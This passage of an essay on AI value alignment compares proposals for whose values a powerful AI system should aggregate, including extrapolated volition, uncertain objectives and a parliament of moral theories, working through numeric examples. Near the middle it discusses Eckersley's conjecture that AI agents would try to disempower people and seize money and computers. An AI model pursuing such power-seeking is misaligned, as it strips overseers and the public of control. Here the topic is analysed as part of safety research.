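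The possible harm is also larger. Digital minds may be easy to copy, and it may be hard to tell whether they suffer. People who settled other planets might spread wild animals there, along with the hunger and disease they suffer in the wild. Moret therefore wants to include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient.

This is a strong argument for protecting animals but a weaker one for consulting them. Parents protect a baby without asking what it would want if it knew more and thought faster, and a squirrel's extrapolated volition is even harder to make sense of. A system could instead count the squirrel's welfare directly. Moret replies that an ordinary human can't work out her own extrapolated volition either, so the squirrel's limits differ from hers only in degree. But a human already has opinions about how society should be run, which give the extrapolation a starting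 point.

Future beings join Moret's base when they begin to exist, so those already in the base decide who comes next. Like Hibbard, Moret worries that a system designed to satisfy whoever will exist after each action would create minds that are easy to satisfy. If there are no animals in the example, the ten alone choose between the four futures, as they do under Yudkowsky's proposal. The two proposals differ only after that choice. In Future 4, Moret's system would immediately consult the 200 artificial minds, while Yudkowsky's would do so only if the ten had wanted it to.

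Moret claims that this would make vast suffering caused by the system almost impossible, since the victims would join the base as soon as they existed and would strongly oppose their own suffering. That is too confident, because the system would first have to recognise that they are sentient, and their wishes would then have to prevail over those of everyone who benefits. Members of the base could also create allies. If the ten were split six to four on some question, the six might create 200 minds that agreed with them, making the split 206 to four. Moret thinks extrapolated people would know better than to hand control to easily satisfied minds with worthless preferences, but they might not see like-minded allies that way.

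### Deciding whom to ask

Seth Baum (2020) argues that proposals like these have a weak ethical basis, because society has no single aggregate view for an AI system to discover. The result depends on whose views the designers include (standing), how they identify those views (measurement), and how they combine them (aggregation).

Even once we settle who has standing, the result depends on how we measure their values. In the British survey about catastrophes, participants were far more likely to find extinction uniquely bad if the question described a long, happy future. The description may have informed them better, or it may have led them to an answer. An extrapolation that lets people "know more" also has to choose which facts they consider and in what order, unless the order makes no difference.

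Yudkowsky had accepted the basic point, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." His defence is that programmers can at least avoid giving their own opinions extra weight. He argues that we should follow the advice we would want terrorists to follow if they were about to build such a system, and we would not want them to write in their own moral code. Arbital gives a similar example about the ancient Greeks, who might have programmed a superintelligence to arrange glorious deaths in battle.

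This is a good reason not to write today's opinions permanently into a powerful system, and it answers the objection that all choices of a base are equally selfish. It doesn't show that giving each living person an equal say is fair to people who will live later, since the Greeks' descendants would have had reason to object even to an equal vote among Greeks.

Anyone who wanted to influence such a system would also have a reason to change the society it consults. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people might do this through fertility policy or even genocide. Consulting only people alive on a fixed date removes the reason to have children for their votes, but it also makes it matter more who is alive on that date.

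### Giving the system uncertain objectives

A single person may also find every condition in Arrhenius's theorem compelling and, even after long thought, not know which to give up. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley (2019) concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function in the strict sense, because it would have to violate one of the conditions and leave no room for uncertainty about which one to give up. He means systems that ration medical care or advise on prison sentences, as well as more powerful future systems.

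Learning from human feedback doesn't solve the problem. If the system turns the feedback into a complete ranking, the ranking must violate some condition, and the human supervisors' choices will already contain the conflict. In a footnote, Eckersley adds that a system that pools existing people's preferences may commit itself to a "dictatorship of the present".

Eckersley considers two kinds of uncertain objective. The first is a partial order, which can rank one outcome above another, rank them equal or declare them incomparable. Suppose that three principles conflict. One requires B to be at least as good as A, another requires C to be at least as good as B, and the third requires A to be better than C. We can't leave only the last comparison uncertain, because the first two imply that C is at least as good as A. At least two of the comparisons have to be uncertain, and Eckersley proves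 that this holds for a cycle of any length.

The second kind of objective gives a probability that one outcome is better than another. If n principles form a cycle, every complete ranking breaks at least one of them, so the probabilities of breaking each must add up to at least 1. At least one principle must then have a probability of 1/n or more of being broken. With four principles in the cycle, the system cannot be more than 75% confident in each of them.

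Neither approach refutes Arrhenius. If a principle ranks one population at least as high as another, a system that treats the two as incomparable avoids reversing that ranking but still doesn't satisfy the principle.

Eckersley suggests that a system that cannot decide between actions might, for example, do nothing, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or ask a human. If it has probabilities, it could take the action most likely to be best when that action leads the next by some margin, and otherwise ask. Suppose that a system assigns a probability of 40% to the value that counts only the ten, 35% to the one that counts the lineage and 25% to the one that counts everyone. These are then the probabilities that Future 1, Future 3 and Future 4, respectively, are best. Future 1 leads by only five percentage points, so a system that requires a lead of ten will ask a human. It can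 only ask the ten, so the living still make the final decision.

The uncertainty also has to affect how the system acts. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would multiply each value's score by its probability and add up the results:

Future 1: 0.40 × 1,000 + 0.35 × 1,000 + 0.25 × 1,000 = 1,000

Future 2: 0.40 × 400 + 0.35 × 5,400 + 0.25 × 5,400 = 3,400

Future 3: 0.40 × 400 + 0.35 × 6,400 + 0.25 × 6,400 = 4,000

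Future 4: 0.40 × 400 + 0.35 × 400 + 0.25 × 12,400 = 3,400

It would choose Future 3 without asking anybody. As long as the probabilities stayed the same, it would behave exactly like a system that was certain of one utility function.

Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will nearly always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives. The second claim seems doubtful for a system that plans to resolve its uncertainty by research, since it may try to secure money and computers first, whatever the answer turns out to be.

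Aliman and Kester (2019) respond to Arrhenius differently in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*. They want the present society to write an AI system's utility function and keep revising it. The function would score whole courses of events by how people feel when they imagine or simulate those events. Few people today would welcome the vast population of the Repugnant Conclusion. But its members might find it just as repugnant to move to a small, very happy population, because most of them would have to die out. Aliman and Kester claim that the impossibility theorem does not apply once the ranking depends on the mental states of those who make it.

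This is plausible, since the theorem compares populations with other things equal, and here the path between them also matters. But it gives up on a ranking that different generations could share. The ten and the members of D may each have a satisfactory ranking from their own position and still disagree about whether D should have existed. Meanwhile, the system follows the ranking of whoever is alive.

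### A parliament of values

An uncertain agent could seek a compromise among its values instead of declaring itself torn. Bostrom (2009) suggested that someone unsure which moral theory is true should imagine a parliament of delegates from each theory. He called this a metaphor and admitted that it was "a bit under-determined". *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to your confidence in it, and you do what the parliament would decide.

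We can give the three values 40, 35 and 25 delegates. The table shows what happens under three voting rules if the delegates do not bargain.

| Voting rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Each delegate votes for one future and the most votes win | Future 1 |
| The futures compete in pairs | Future 3 |
| Each future's chance of winning equals its share of the vote | 40% Future 1, 35% Future 3, 25% Future 4 |

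In the paired votes, Future 3 beats Future 1 by 60 to 40, and Future 4 by 35 to 25 because the delegates for the ten are indifferent and abstain. Newberry and Ord favour the last rule, proportional chances voting. It encourages compromise by giving every delegate's vote some effect, but without a compromise it leaves a 65% chance that there will be no further humans.

Bargaining can change all of these results. The 40 delegates for the ten don't care whether Future 3 or Future 4 happens, so they can trade their votes. If the 25 who count everyone's welfare promised to support more medical research for the ten, the 40 might help them pass Future 4 by 65 to 35. Such trades let each group of delegates win on the issues it cares about most. But whether humanity continues could then depend on what else is on the parliament's agenda.

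Eckersley denies that a parliament escapes the impossibility theorems. If the delegates produce a complete ranking of populations, it will violate one of the theorems' conditions no matter how they vote. In practice, his uncertain system can stop and ask, while a parliament produces a decision, which makes the parliament more useful in an emergency. His system is safer when there is time to wait, provided that waiting does not itself decide the matter. If the ten grow too old to have children while their system deliberates, they will have no descendants.

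What the seats represent also matters. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation, which combines moral values or handles uncertainty about them, from social aggregation, which manages disagreement between people. The 40 delegates for the ten might stand for one person's 40% confidence in a theory, or for the 40% of a population who accept it. If they stand for confidence, she should remove some when she hears a good argument against the theory. If they stand for people, she shouldn't take away anyone's vote because of a bad argument.

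Arbital describes a social version, in which a minority that cares intensely about animals can spend most of its influence on protecting them. In a note that Yudkowsky added in 2023, he credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in one form of it. Suppose that, if negotiations fail, a randomly chosen member gets to decide everything, that 1% of members sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and that the suffering would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. If all the others agree on what a good future is, the value of failed negotiations to them is

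0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is worse than getting nothing, which would be worth 0. The other 99% would therefore do better to give the cruel 1% everything they asked for in exchange for not carrying out the torture. Proportional chances voting is open to the same kind of threat. The designers could exclude such members or start the negotiations from a safer default, but either would be another ethical decision made before anyone votes.

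### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on its object

Many practical decisions don't require people to settle what they ultimately value. If an asteroid threatened the ten, people holding any of the three values would favour deflecting it, as long as that required little sacrifice. The asteroid would kill the ten, end the human lineage and prevent whatever welfare might have followed.

Surveys that find broad support for preventing extinction therefore reveal little about what people want to preserve. Coleman and colleagues found similar majorities in America and China who thought extinction would be bad. The similarity is encouraging for anyone who hopes people's wishes will cohere, though two countries are a small part of humanity. But the participants' main reasons are consistent with wanting to preserve different things, and we can't tell from their answers how many would accept equally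 happy people of unconnected origin in place of our descendants, or how many would prefer Future 4 to Future 3.

A system of the kind Yudkowsky describes could act on the part of their values that people share. He suggests that it might at first give civilisation only "emergency first aid", such as help that nearly everyone would want, and leave people to work out the rest. This needs much less agreement than choosing a final object for humanity's values, and the system could predict that agreement much more confidently. But some early decisions would favour one object over another. If the system had to decide how many artificial minds people may create and whether those minds can vote, it could not wait for the larger question to be settled, because its decision would change who would settle it.
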